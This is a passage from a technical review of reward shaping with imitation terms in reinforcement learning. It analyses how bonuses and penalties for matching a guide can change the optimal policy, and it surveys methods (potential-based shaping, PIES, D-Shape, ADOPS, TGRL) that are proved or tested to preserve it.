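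Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) documented an early case of this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments, described in a passage that Klassen quotes, rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, gaining reward while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing while it headed away. A bonus for matching a guide is one-sided in the same way, although this experiment had no guide.

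Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which each step has a reward of −1 and the last step reaches a goal worth 100. Adding 3 for every step towards the goal raises the reward for a forward step to 2 and leaves the reward for a backward step at −1. Stepping forward and back now gains the agent 1 each time, so without discounting it can collect unlimited reward by repeating this, and reaching the goal is no longer optimal. If the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, a backward step has a reward of −4 and the round trip totals −2, as it did before the addition.

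With discounting, a constant reward b at every step is of potential form, with Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state, so it does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, the terminal potential must be zero, so the reward at the final step would have to be b/(1 − γ) instead of b. At γ = 0.95 that is 20b, which compensates the agent for the later rewards it loses by finishing. An ordinary imitation bonus does not include this larger final reward.

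### A single choice between the task and the guide

How far an imitation term moves the optimum is easiest to see with a single action. Let the task reward be −(a − 1)², so that the best action is a = 1. The guide always chooses 0, and the imitation term is the negative squared distance to it. The shaped reward is then

−(a − 1)² − λa².

The derivative of the shaped reward, −2(a − 1) − 2λa, is zero at a = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, the best action under the shaped reward is 0.67, and the task reward there is −0.11 instead of 0. Any positive λ moves the optimum, but a small λ reduces the task reward very little, because the loss is (λ/(1 + λ))², which is roughly λ² when λ is small. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.008.

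The optimum depends heavily on the closeness metric. The table compares the optimum under the squared penalty with the optimum under the bounded bonus described earlier, exp(−10a²).

| λ | Best action, squared penalty | Task loss | Best action, bounded bonus | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
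| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

With the bounded bonus, the optimal action stays within 0.001 of 1 until λ reaches about 0.89, then jumps to about 0.11, close to the guide's action. An engineer who raises λ gradually and sees no harm at λ = 0.5 would have no warning of the change by λ = 1. The squared penalty gives plenty of warning, but it does some harm at every positive weight.

### A corridor with a shortcut

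Time matters in tasks with many steps, unlike in a single choice. For example, suppose a corridor leads to a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.95. The guide's route takes 10 steps, and a shortcut that the guide does not use takes 4. The learner earns a bonus b, which is λ times an imitation term of 1, at each step where its action matches the guide's, and no bonus on the shortcut.

The goal reward arrives on the last step, so the first step's reward is undiscounted and the tenth step's is multiplied by γ⁹. The returns are

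shortcut: γ³ = 0.857

guide's route: γ⁹ + b(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) = 0.630 + 8.03b.

The guide's route becomes better when 8.03b exceeds the difference of 0.227, which happens when b is above about 0.028. This bonus is small compared with a goal worth 1, but the learner collects it ten times.

A larger bonus creates a further possibility. One step before the goal, the learner can enter and earn 1 + b, after which the episode is over. It can instead step back, earning nothing, then step forward as the guide would, earning b, and repeat this for ever. Seen from the state next to the goal, the second option is worth

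γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²) = 9.74b.

This is more than 1 + b when b is above 1/8.74, or about 0.114. Above that value, the optimal policy follows the guide's route for nine steps and then steps back and forth in front of the goal without entering it. Turning back earlier would be worse, since each step along the guide's route earns a bonus without requiring a step back.

The table gives the discounted return of each behaviour, with the highest in each row being the optimum.

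| b | Shortcut | Guide's route | Back and forth before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

The learner switches from the shortcut to the guide's route because the guide is imperfect, but its switch to stepping back and forth doesn't depend on the guide's quality. With the shortcut closed, the guide's route would be the best one available, and a learner with a bonus above 0.114 would still never reach the goal.

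Both thresholds depend heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.995, the value in the rocket task, the learner should abandon the shortcut once b passes about 0.003 and stop entering the goal once b passes about 0.010. Later bonuses count for more when discounting is weak, so an endless supply of them is worth more relative to a single prize. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* describes the same difficulty in agents that learn from rewards given by human trainers. Trainers tend to give positive reward, and with little discounting the agent can then earn more reward by repeating "positive circuits" than by completing the task.

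A learner that steps back and forth matches the guide only on every second step. If it could match the guide at every step without finishing, for example because the guide hovers in some states, a bonus above (1 − γ)/γ would be enough to make never finishing optimal. That threshold is about 0.053 at γ = 0.95 and 0.005 at γ = 0.995.

### How much task return a penalty can cost

The problem of delay disappears if the imitation term is a penalty that is zero when the learner takes the guide's action. Let d(s, a) ≥ 0 be this penalty before it is multiplied by its weight λ, so the shaped reward is r − λd. Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let D(π) be the expected discounted sum of d under π, which measures how much π disagrees with the guide over an episode. Let π* be an optimal policy for the task and π_λ an optimal policy for the shaped reward.

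Under the shaped reward, π_λ does at least as well as any other policy, including π*:

J(π_λ) − λD(π_λ) ≥ J(π*) − λD(π*).

Moving the terms around gives

J(π*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ[D(π*) − D(π_λ)] ≤ λD(π*).

The second step only drops D(π_λ), which cannot be negative. So the task return that the learner loses at the shaped optimum is at most λ times the optimal policy's discounted disagreement with the guide. If the guide is itself optimal, we can take π* to be the guide, so D(π*) is zero and the loss is zero for every λ. With an imperfect guide, the loss goes to zero as λ does.

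In the one-step example, the optimal action, 1, has a disagreement of 1 with the guide, so at λ = 0.5 the bound is 0.5, while the actual loss is 0.11. The tighter middle expression, which subtracts the learner's remaining disagreement, gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.44), or 0.28. The bound is loose here because the learner can compromise between the two actions.

No such compromise is possible in a corridor. Suppose the learner is penalized by p for each step that differs from the guide's. The shortcut's total return is then 0.857 − 3.71p, where 3.71 is the discounted count of its four steps, and the guide's route returns 0.630. They tie at p ≈ 0.061. A learner that takes the guide's route at that weight loses 0.227 of task return, which equals the bound, 0.061 × 3.71. So no tighter bound can be given in terms of λ and D(π*) alone.

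Stepping back and forth is never optimal under this penalty, because each step back loses p and the step forward brings no reward. The penalty and a bonus of the same size also lead to different optimal policies. At 0.05, the bonus makes the guide's route optimal, but under the penalty the shortcut still has the higher return, 0.672 against 0.630. A bonus of b for matching the guide equals a reward of b at every step minus a penalty of b for not matching, so the two terms differ only by a constant. This constant doesn't change the optimal policy if all episodes have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. But if the learner can decide when the episode ends, the constant rewards it for staying longer.

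The derivation also holds for KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero when the two policies agree. If the optimal policy is deterministic, its disagreement with the guide is the sum of −ln of the probabilities the guide gives to the actions it takes. In the earlier two-action example, where the guide gave the better action a probability of 0.1, the bound on the loss at λ = 0.25 is 0.25 × ln 10, or 0.58, and the actual loss is 0.14.

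Over long episodes the bound can become too weak to use. Suppose a guide gives each of the optimal actions in a 200-step landing a probability of one half. The disagreement is ln 2 = 0.69 per step, which adds up to about 88 when discounted at γ = 0.995. The landing is worth 0.37, so λ must be below about 0.004 for the bound to rule out losing the whole landing. If the guide gives probability zero to an action that every optimal policy needs, the disagreement is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

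The second half of the derivation does not hold for plain log-likelihood, because its penalty is not zero for a perfect copy of a guide that randomises. If an optimal guide chooses at random between two equally good actions, the learner incurs a penalty of 0.69λ whichever one it takes, so it might prefer a worse route on which the guide is more certain. With this penalty, an optimal guide guarantees no loss only if it always takes the same action in a given state.

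### When a penalty makes it better to stop early

A positive imitation bonus encourages the learner to prolong an episode, while a penalty for deviating from the guide encourages it to end the episode before more penalties accumulate. The incentive to end early disappears if the learner can reproduce the guide exactly, because copying the guide incurs no penalty, however long the episode lasts. Failing early could then be optimal only if its return were higher than the guide's task return.

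In practice the learner often cannot match the guide. It may keep some randomness in its actions to explore, which can incur a large KL penalty. The guide may also be privileged, meaning it acts on information the learner does not have. For example, a rocket guide that can measure the wind will steer differently in two situations that look identical to a learner that cannot, so the learner will fail to match the guide at least some of the time.

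Suppose this unavoidable disagreement adds a weighted penalty of 0.01 per step. A landing at step 200 earns 0.37 in task return and incurs 1.27 in penalties, for a total of −0.90. A flight that fails at step 20 earns no task return but incurs only 0.19 in penalties, for a total of −0.19. Failing quickly is therefore better than landing at step 200, as it is for any unavoidable penalty above about 0.0034 per step. Under the task reward alone, landing would be better.

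The bound on the loss still holds here if π* is the best policy the learner can follow. But D(π*) now includes disagreement the learner cannot avoid, so an excellent guide no longer makes the bound zero. In the rocket example, the penalty for disagreement over a full landing is 1.27 and the landing is worth 0.37, so the bound does not rule out the learner losing all of that value.

Adding a constant to the penalty at every step weakens the incentive to stop early, but too large a constant brings back the incentive to delay. The right constant depends on how much disagreement with the guide is unavoidable. The designer usually doesn't know this in advance, and it changes as the learner improves. Running every episode for the same number of steps removes both incentives, if the imitation term still applies after the learner reaches the goal or crashes. Otherwise the designer needs to change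 the form of the imitation term or remove it before training ends.

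## Methods proved to keep the task's optimal policy

A bonus for matching the guide's actions can change the optimal policy, but researchers have published proofs that three ways of using a guide keep it the same. The first makes the extra reward depend on how well the guide would do from each state. The second corrects for the bonus when the learner chooses an action, and the third fades the bonus to nothing during training. One of the proofs was wrong, and the correct ones don't establish how long training takes.

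### The guide's value function as a potential

Let V_g(s) be the expected task return if the guide takes over in state s. This value depends only on the state, so it can serve as the potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

γV_g(s′) − V_g(s).

The learner gets extra reward for reaching states from which the guide would do well, whatever action it took to get there. Multiplying V_g by a weight λ gives another potential, so no choice of λ changes the optimal policy.

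In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) studied this choice of potential, using costs instead of rewards. They estimated V_g from demonstrations with temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves the estimate for a state towards the reward that followed it plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

The corridor from the previous section shows what the potential does. The guide's route to the goal takes 10 steps and the shortcut takes 4, with γ = 0.95. Suppose that a guide placed on the shortcut would turn back and take its usual route. The guide's value then falls with each step the learner takes along the shortcut.

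| Step on the shortcut | V_g before | V_g after | Task reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.599 | 0 | −0.061 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0 | −0.058 |
| 3 | 0.569 | 0.540 | 0 | −0.055 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0 (goal) | 1 | 0.460 |

On the shortcut, the discounted shaped rewards add up to 0.227. On the guide's route, the shaped reward is exactly zero at every step. The shortcut is therefore better by 0.227, the same margin as under the task reward alone. The agent no longer gains reward by stepping back and forth in front of the goal, because each step back earns about −0.10 and each step forward earns 0.

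The first three steps of the shortcut still have negative rewards, so a learner has to look four steps ahead to see that the shortcut is better. If V_g were equal to the optimal value function, the learner would only have to look one step ahead, because the best action in every state would have an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action would have a negative one.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much task return a learner can lose by planning over a short horizon when V_g differs from the optimal value by ε. If the learner always takes the action with the highest immediate shaped reward, the loss can be proportional to εγ/(1 − γ). If it maximises the sum of shaped rewards over k steps, the loss is at most on the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.95, the factor multiplying ε is 19 for one step and about 1.5 for ten. In the corridor, a learner with k = 3 would stay on the guide's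 route, while one with k = 4 would take the shortcut. A shorter horizon makes learning easier, but the optimal policy is certain to stay the same only if the learner maximises the shaped reward over the whole episode.

The potential must also be zero in every terminal state. A network trained to estimate V_g will usually output a nonzero value for a landed or crashed rocket, so the program has to replace that value with zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero in the last state of an episode cut off by a time limit. Otherwise the learner could keep the potential it had built up without finishing the task.

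A weak guide provides a weak potential. The rocket's baseline controller lands 8% of the time, so if it lands at about step 200, its average value at the start of an episode is only about 0.03. Its value is zero in every state from which it never lands, so the potential does not help the agent choose among those states.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential over states cannot tell the learner to take the guide's action. In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the idea to pairs of states and actions, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The extra reward becomes

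γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the learner's next action. A designer could set Φ to 0.1 for the guide's action in each state and to 0 for all others.

The potential of each action now enters two rewards, with a plus sign in the reward for the previous step and a minus sign in the reward for the current one. After discounting, the two cancel. But an action value counts only the rewards from the current step onwards, so it includes only the second:

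Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

A learner that picked the action with the highest Q_shaped would be biased against the guide. In the earlier example of a robot that can open a door with either hand, suppose using the left hand, as the guide does, is worth 1.05 and using the right is worth 1.00. A potential of 0.1 on the left hand makes the shaped values 0.95 and 1.00, so the learner would use the wrong hand. The learner therefore has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q_shaped + Φ, which restores the values to 1.05 and 1.00.

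With this correction, the potential affects only the order in which the learner tries actions. At the start of training, its estimates of Q_shaped are typically zero, so Q_shaped + Φ is highest for the guide's action and the learner tries that first. As the estimates improve, they come to include −Φ, which cancels the Φ added when choosing actions. If the guide's action is worse than another, the learner can learn this and stop using it.

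The correction is easy to apply if the learner chooses actions by comparing their values. But an actor network outputs actions directly, so the designer has to add Φ to the critic's estimates before using them to train the actor.

### A conversion that could change the optimum

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into a potential. Advice here means any bounded extra reward f(s, a), such as 1 for taking the guide's action and 0 otherwise. The aim was to find a potential whose shaping reward equals the advice, so that

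Φ(s, a) = −f(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

This equation has the same form as the one for an action value, with −f as the reward. A program can therefore learn Φ the same way it learns Q, updating both after every step. The extra reward at step t is γΦ_{t+1}(s′, a′) − Φ_t(s, a), which uses the latest estimates of Φ.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the learner should add back the initial potential, Φ₀. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, the learner can choose actions by Q_shaped alone.

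Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the telescoping sum. The value of an action at step t adds up the rewards from step t onwards, so the potential left over after the cancellations is the current one, Φ_t(s, a). The initial potential is left over only if the sum starts at the very first step of training. At every later step,

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a),

and by then Φ_t is no longer zero. It has been learned with −f as its reward, so it approaches minus the discounted total of future advice. Subtracting it therefore adds that total to the value of the action. The learner ends up maximising the task return plus the advice, just as it would if the designer had added f to the reward directly.

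The original experiments could not have revealed this because the advice in them was good. In one, an agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid to the bottom right corner and received advice of 1 for every move right or down. In the other, an agent balanced a pole on a cart and received advice for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both experiments and also found that the advice sped up learning.

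The next experiment used bad advice on a 2 by 2 grid, where reaching the goal was worth 1 and each move away from it earned advice of 1. An agent next to the goal could enter it and earn 1, or step away, earn 1 immediately and still have later rewards to collect. The agent with the converted advice did not converge to the optimal policy, and raising the initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help. An agent that added back Φ_t did find the optimal policy.

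The corrected method had a different problem. It learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the potential Φ changing during training. Suppose Φ was −0.5 for a good action when the learner received its shaping reward, and has since fallen to −0.8. The reward raised the action's estimated value by up to 0.5, but the correction now lowers it by 0.8, so the learner underrates the action because the advice recommended it.

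### Fading the advice

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler replacement, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). It leaves the reward unchanged, as do methods in which the guide only starts the episodes. The program learns two sets of values, Q from the task reward and a second set, A, from the advice. A(s, a) is the discounted total of advice the learner can expect after taking action a. When not exploring, the learner picks the action with the highest

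Q(s, a) + λA(s, a).

The weight λ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 50, the advice is gone after 50 episodes.

In the 2 by 2 grid, PIES found the optimal policy with the bad advice and learned slightly faster than an unadvised agent with the good advice. It also sped up learning on the larger grid and the cart. But the researchers chose C separately for each case, and the best value in the 2 by 2 grid was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. An engineer who doesn't know how good a guide is can't choose C this way. Other methods adjust λ during training by comparing the learner with an unguided one.

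Once λ reaches zero, the learner's objective is the task return alone, however bad the advice was. The same is true of any method that fades out the imitation term completely, including kickstarting, which fades out a term in the training loss. But even with the right objective, an agent can fail to find the best policy.

Convergence proofs for learners of this kind assume that the agent never stops exploring. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, 2020), a master's thesis with the same title as the joint paper, states that the agent must keep visiting every state-action pair, in principle infinitely often. But real training is finite, and designers often reduce random exploration and the advice over the same period.

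In the corridor, for instance, a learner that has followed the guide may have an accurate value estimate for the 10-step route but no information about the shortcut. Suppose it has four possible moves, picks one at random 5% of the time, and otherwise turns back from any square of the shortcut. The chance of four correct random moves in a row is (0.05/4)⁴, or about one in 40 million. The learner will probably never find the shortcut, even though taking it is optimal for the learner's objective. A policy network trained by small updates can similarly get stuck if every small departure from the guide's behaviour lowers the return.

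The tests of PIES included bad advice only in the grid of four squares, where random moves soon reach every square, so they provide little evidence about this risk. If the designer fades the bonus as part of the reward, the critic's estimates still include bonuses that the learner no longer receives, and the critic has to relearn them. PIES avoids this by learning separate values for the task reward and the bonus.

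### Demonstrated states as goals

Sometimes an engineer has a recording of a demonstrator but no guide policy to query. Brys and colleagues (2015) used such recordings to build a potential that rises as the learner's state becomes more similar to the demonstrator's. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) builds on this approach and needs only one demonstration, which can be flawed and need not include the demonstrator's actions.

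At each step, D-Shape adds the demonstrator's next state to the learner's observation as a goal. The potential is the negative of the distance between the learner's state and its current goal, so the learner earns extra reward for keeping up with the demonstrator. D-Shape also reuses each experience with different goals, chosen at random from all the states the learner reached in that episode. It recalculates the shaping reward for the new goals and leaves the task reward unchanged. This lets the learner practise reaching goals even in episodes where it strayed far from the demonstration.

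The proof first shows that adding a goal to the observation does not change the best action, because the goal affects neither the task reward nor what happens next in the environment. The invariance theorem then applies because the potential depends only on the observation, which now includes the goal. The proof assumes that each new goal depends only on the previous state, goal and action, a condition that Wang and colleagues say their program approximately satisfies. It also assumes that training has covered the goals used afterwards.

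The tests of D-Shape used empty square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30. Each step gave a reward of −1, and an episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 500 steps. One demonstration was optimal, and three others ended at the wrong square, 2, 4 or 6 steps from the goal on the two smaller grids and 4, 8 or 12 on the largest. D-Shape reached the optimal return with all four demonstrations. With the optimal one, it learned faster than both an unguided agent and an adapted version of Brys and colleagues' method.

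Wang and colleagues also tested an ordinary imitation reward, equal to minus the distance to the demonstrator's next state, which is not guaranteed to keep the optimal policy. With a weight of λ = 1, it too reached the optimal return with every demonstration, though more slowly than D-Shape. At λ = 25, it moved away from the optimal return. The grid results therefore show that this kind of reward can fail when its weight is large, but not that a guarantee is necessary when the weight is small.

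Wang and colleagues removed parts of D-Shape and found that most of the gain in speed came from the potential, and most of the rest from reusing experience with new goals. Adding goals to the observation did not help by itself. The grids were also unusually favourable, because the distance to the goal in an empty grid is almost exactly the number of steps left. A potential based on distance is therefore close to the best possible when the demonstration is good. In a maze, the same potential could reward a learner for walking into a dead end next to the demonstrator's path.

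### Correcting a bonus only where it matters

Potential-based methods cancel the extra reward's effect on every policy's return, which is more than is needed to keep the best actions best. The ADOPS method, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), instead changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions look good.

ADOPS uses separate estimates of the value of the task reward and the value of the bonuses. Let V and Q be the task values under the learner's current policy, and let B(s) be the expected future bonuses from state s. An action with an immediate bonus f is exactly as good as the current policy if

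Q(s, a) + f + γB(s′) = V(s) + B(s).

The program solves this for f to find the break-even bonus. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, the program lowers any bonus at or above the break-even value to just below it. If the action is at least as good for the task, the program raises any bonus below the break-even value to that value. It leaves all other bonuses unchanged.

In the door example, suppose using the right hand is worth 1.05 for the task and using the left hand is worth 1.00, and the learner gets a bonus of 0.1 for using its left hand as the guide does. If the learner currently uses its right hand and there are no later bonuses, the break-even bonus for the left hand is 0.05. The program cuts the bonus from 0.1 to just below 0.05, so the right hand remains better.

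If the learner currently uses its left hand, the program gives the right hand a bonus of 0.05. Both hands are then worth 1.10, so the learner has no reason to switch. The proof assumes that training never settles on a tied policy like this one. If the learner uses its right hand even occasionally, the right hand becomes strictly better, so a learner that keeps exploring should find it. The main proof also assumes exact values, and the extension to estimated values requires the learning algorithm to converge with bounded errors.

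Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that agents normally need a bonus for exploring. Their bonus rewarded novelty, not agreement with a guide. Across 20 training runs per version, all three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus. The difference was statistically significant for only one version (p = 0.038), which phases in the correction during training because the value estimates are poor at first.

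One variant of PIES faded the bonus within the reward, reaching zero halfway through training. It did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. In this game, the agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep scoring. An imitation bonus might be easier to remove, since a learner that has copied a working guide can already earn some task reward, but this was not tested.

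With an earlier potential-based method, the agent did much worse and never scored a point. This method gives bonuses throughout an episode, then applies a penalty at the last step that is large enough to cancel them all after discounting. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the penalty could reach about 10¹⁹, and the agent quickly learned to stand still. The same problem would arise with an imitation bonus. In a 200-step rocket landing with γ = 0.995, an agent that earned a bonus of 0.01 at every earlier step would receive a final penalty of about 3.4, compared with a reward of 1 for landing. The penalty would not change the optimal policy, but it could make the reward for landing much harder to learn from.

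### Why a guarantee does not make learning fast

Potential-based shaping can have exactly the same effect as changing a learner's initial values. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a learner with a table of values, trained with a fixed potential Φ(s) over states, updates in the same way as an unshaped learner whose initial values are higher by Φ(s). The two also behave identically if their rule for choosing actions depends only on differences between values. The potential can give the learner a head start, but whether it helps depends on the values the learner already had.

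Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 by 25 grid, using the best potential, the optimal value function. Training succeeded when all the initial values were zero but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

This happens because in Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, trying an action for the first time raises its estimated value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial value. At γ = 0.95, that threshold is 0.05 for an initial value of 1. With this potential, the best action has a shaped reward of 0, so its value falls like all the others, and the learner moves on to actions it has not tried. With an initial value of −1, the threshold is −0.05. Far from the goal, even a step in the wrong direction has a shaped reward of about −0.01, so its value rises and the learner repeats it.

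Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct the mismatch. This changes the reward for each ordinary step by some amount b. Müller and Kudenko derive the value of b that offsets both the initial values and the usual task reward per step. On a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, only this value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

Such a constant also changes the reward for ending an episode. With a task reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and initial values of zero, the matching b is 1, and the agent receives an extra 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it ends by running out of time. In the experiments, some runs then kept returning to squares where the time limit had ended an earlier episode. The optimal policy was unchanged, but those runs did not find it in the time available.

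The scale of the potential also affects learning. When an agent enters the goal, it receives the task reward minus the potential of the state it just left. If the goal is worth 1 and that potential is 3, the shaped reward is −2, so finishing looks bad until the agent learns that the alternatives are worse. A high potential can also penalise slow progress. At γ = 0.95, moving from a potential of 0.8 to 0.83 adds a reward of about −0.01, even though the move is in the right direction. In practice, λ therefore still needs tuning, although every value of λ leaves the same policy optimal.

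Neural networks make the effect on speed harder to predict. Their initial values vary from state to state, and an update for one state can change the values of states the agent has not visited. Müller and Kudenko found that a suitable constant also helped a network learn to drive a car out of a valley. In pole balancing, however, the exact constant made little difference as long as it did not raise the reward per step. Bahrpeyma notes that Wiewiora's equivalence does not automatically extend to networks.

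Networks also often train on stored experience, which can break the guarantee if the potential is still changing. If the program stores −Φ(s) when the agent leaves a state and later adds γΦ(s′) using a newer version of the potential, the terms from successive steps no longer cancel. The program can avoid this by recalculating both terms with the same version, but each new version changes the rewards the critic is learning to predict, and the proofs do not cover how that affects training.

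## Controlled experiments with flawed guides

Proofs can identify the optimal policy under a shaped reward, but a real learner may never reach it. Several research groups have therefore tested learners with guides whose flaws they understood, often because they had introduced those flaws themselves. A learner can score poorly in such a test because the imitation term made a worse policy optimal, in which case longer training would not help. It can also score poorly because training was too slow or unstable, even though the optimal policy is good.

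For one kind of imitation term, comparing the learner with its guide helps to tell these causes apart. Suppose the term is a penalty that is zero for a perfect copy of the guide, as KL divergence is. As before, J is the task return, D ≥ 0 is the total disagreement with the guide, and π_λ is an optimal policy for the shaped reward. A copy of the guide π_g pays no penalty, so

J(π_λ) − λD(π_λ) ≥ J(π_g).

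The task return of π_λ is therefore at least as high as the guide's, whatever the weight λ. If a learner could copy its guide but scores well below it, training has failed to find the optimum. If it scores between the guide and the best possible policy, the cause could be either failed training or the imitation reward changing the optimum.

### Copying a weak guide too closely

Czarnecki and colleagues tested weak guides in 1,000 random grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. About a tenth of the squares were walls, another tenth subtracted 1 point, and a few ended the episode with a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. The researchers trained a guide by Q-learning and then changed its preferred action in 25% of the states it visited.

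Learners trained only to copy this guide improved at first and then gradually got worse, levelling off at about 2 to 4 points. The guide always took the same action in a given state, so an exact copy repeated every mistake every time. A rough copy gained from the guide's good decisions but still acted partly at random, which helped it get past the mistakes. For example, if the guide steps right from one square and left from the next, an exact copy moves back and forth between the two until a random disturbance frees it, while a half-trained copy soon moves elsewhere. Training was still working during the later decline, since the learners were getting better at copying the guide, which was all they were trained to do.

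Adding the task reward raised the score to about 6.5 points. Czarnecki and colleagues then applied the imitation loss only in states where the guide's value was higher than the learner's, and the score reached about 7, which they describe as the teacher's full performance. They also proved that a learner that satisfies this selective loss in every state does at least as well as its guide. The method needs good value estimates, which in this test came from 100 sampled episodes. The half-point difference could arise because a constant imitation loss keeps pulling the learner towards wrong actions, or because mixing such a loss with rewards can stop training from settling.

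In a more extreme test, the learner started in the middle of a corridor with a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left end. When the guide always walked left, every method that copied its actions failed. A learner whose extra reward was the change in a value function still learned to go right, though it is unclear from the paper which value function was used with the bad guide.

Whether copying must fail in this corridor depends on how the penalty measures differences from the guide. Suppose the learner starts five steps from each end and loses p for each step that differs from the guide's. Without discounting, walking right earns 1 − 5p and walking left earns −1, so walking right is better as long as p is below 0.4. Under a KL penalty, walking right is worse at any positive weight, because the penalty for a step the guide never takes is infinite.

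An experiment with a simulated lunar lander gives a reason to keep the imitation term. In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2020), Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues recorded human landings and cloned a policy from them. The cloned policy scored only −49 on average. They then trained agents by reinforcement learning, some with an added loss for departing from the recorded actions.

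| Training | Average score during training |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on the recordings, imitation loss kept throughout | 262 |
| Same, without the imitation loss at any stage | −106 |
| Task reward only, no recordings | 153 |

The learner without the imitation loss did about as well as the one with it for the first few hundred thousand steps, but then deteriorated, with several sudden collapses. The imitation loss seems to have kept training stable, although each method had only three runs and the standard error without the loss was 197.

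The clone's low score also does not mean that the guide was weak. The loss compared the learner with the humans' own actions in states the humans had visited. A clone can crash because it drifts into unfamiliar states, even if every recorded action was sensible.

### A guide that never presses the button

An excellent guide can also mislead the learner if it acts on information the learner doesn't have. The standard example is Tiger Door. In the version Shenfeld and colleagues used, a robot moves through a maze that contains a goal, a trap and a button. The goal and the trap swap places at random between episodes, and the learner can't tell which is which until it touches the button.

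The guide is a shortest-path algorithm with the full map, so it goes straight to the goal and never touches the button. A learner that copies the guide follows the same route until the corridor splits, then chooses a side at random. It reaches the goal in 50% of episodes, although a learner that visited the button first could always reach it.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) reduces the problem to two doors. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and opening the wrong one gives 0. Listening reduces the reward by 0.1 but reveals which door is correct. The guide opens the correct door without listening. The learner receives an average reward of 0.5 by guessing and 0.9 by listening first.

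Suppose the learner also loses λ for each action that differs from the guide's. Listening and then opening the correct door differs once, so it earns 0.9 − λ. Guessing differs half the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.5λ on average. Guessing becomes optimal when λ exceeds 0.8. This threshold falls as it takes more steps to learn which door is correct. With five steps instead of one, and the same total loss of task reward, it would be about 0.09.

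In a second version by Li and colleagues, the learner cannot gather information by listening. The correct door gives a reward of 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Always opening the left door gives an average reward of 1. A learner that imitates the guide instead learns to choose each door half the time, which gives an average of 0.75.

Whether adding the task reward fixes this depends on the metric. A penalty of λ per mismatch lowers every learner's average reward by 0.5λ, whichever door it prefers, so always opening the left door remains optimal at any weight. Guide-weighted cross-entropy penalises the learner for assigning low probability to either door. At λ = 1, the best learner opens the left door 62% of the time and earns 0.81. At λ = 0.1, it does so 91% of the time and earns 0.95. It earns the full 1 only at λ = 0.

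### Setting the weight by comparison with an unguided learner

A designer rarely knows these thresholds in advance. TGRL, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, adjusts λ during training by comparing a learner that receives the task reward and the imitation term with one that receives only the task reward. The guided learner must earn at least as much task return as the unguided one.

Let π be the guided learner, π_u the unguided learner and λ₀ the largest weight allowed. The guided learner's problem is to maximise

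J(π) − λ₀D(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_u),

where D is here the discounted total of the cross-entropy penalties. A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add m[J(π) − J(π_u)] to the objective, where the *multiplier* m is a number that cannot fall below zero. Collecting terms gives

(1 + m)[J(π) − (λ₀/(1 + m))·D(π)] − mJ(π_u).

The last term does not depend on the guided learner, so that learner faces an ordinary shaped reward with weight λ = λ₀/(1 + m). After each round of training, the program subtracts a small multiple of J(π) − J(π_u) from m. If the guided learner is ahead, m falls and the imitation term gains weight. If it is behind, m rises and the imitation term loses weight. (The paper's pseudocode adds the difference instead, which would strengthen the guide whenever it did harm. The derivation and the text both support subtraction.)

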